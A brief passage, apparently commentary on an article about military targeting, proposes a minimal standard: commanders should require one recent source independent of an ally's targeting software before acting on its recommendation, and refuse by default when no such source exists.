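A usable standard could be very short. For a moving target recommended by an ally's software, it might require one recent source that the software did not produce, and make refusal the default if there is none. The commander could apply this in 90 seconds because the rule would already settle what to do when in doubt. The author's reminder to commanders at the end of the article, "You can say no," is the closest the article comes to such a rule.
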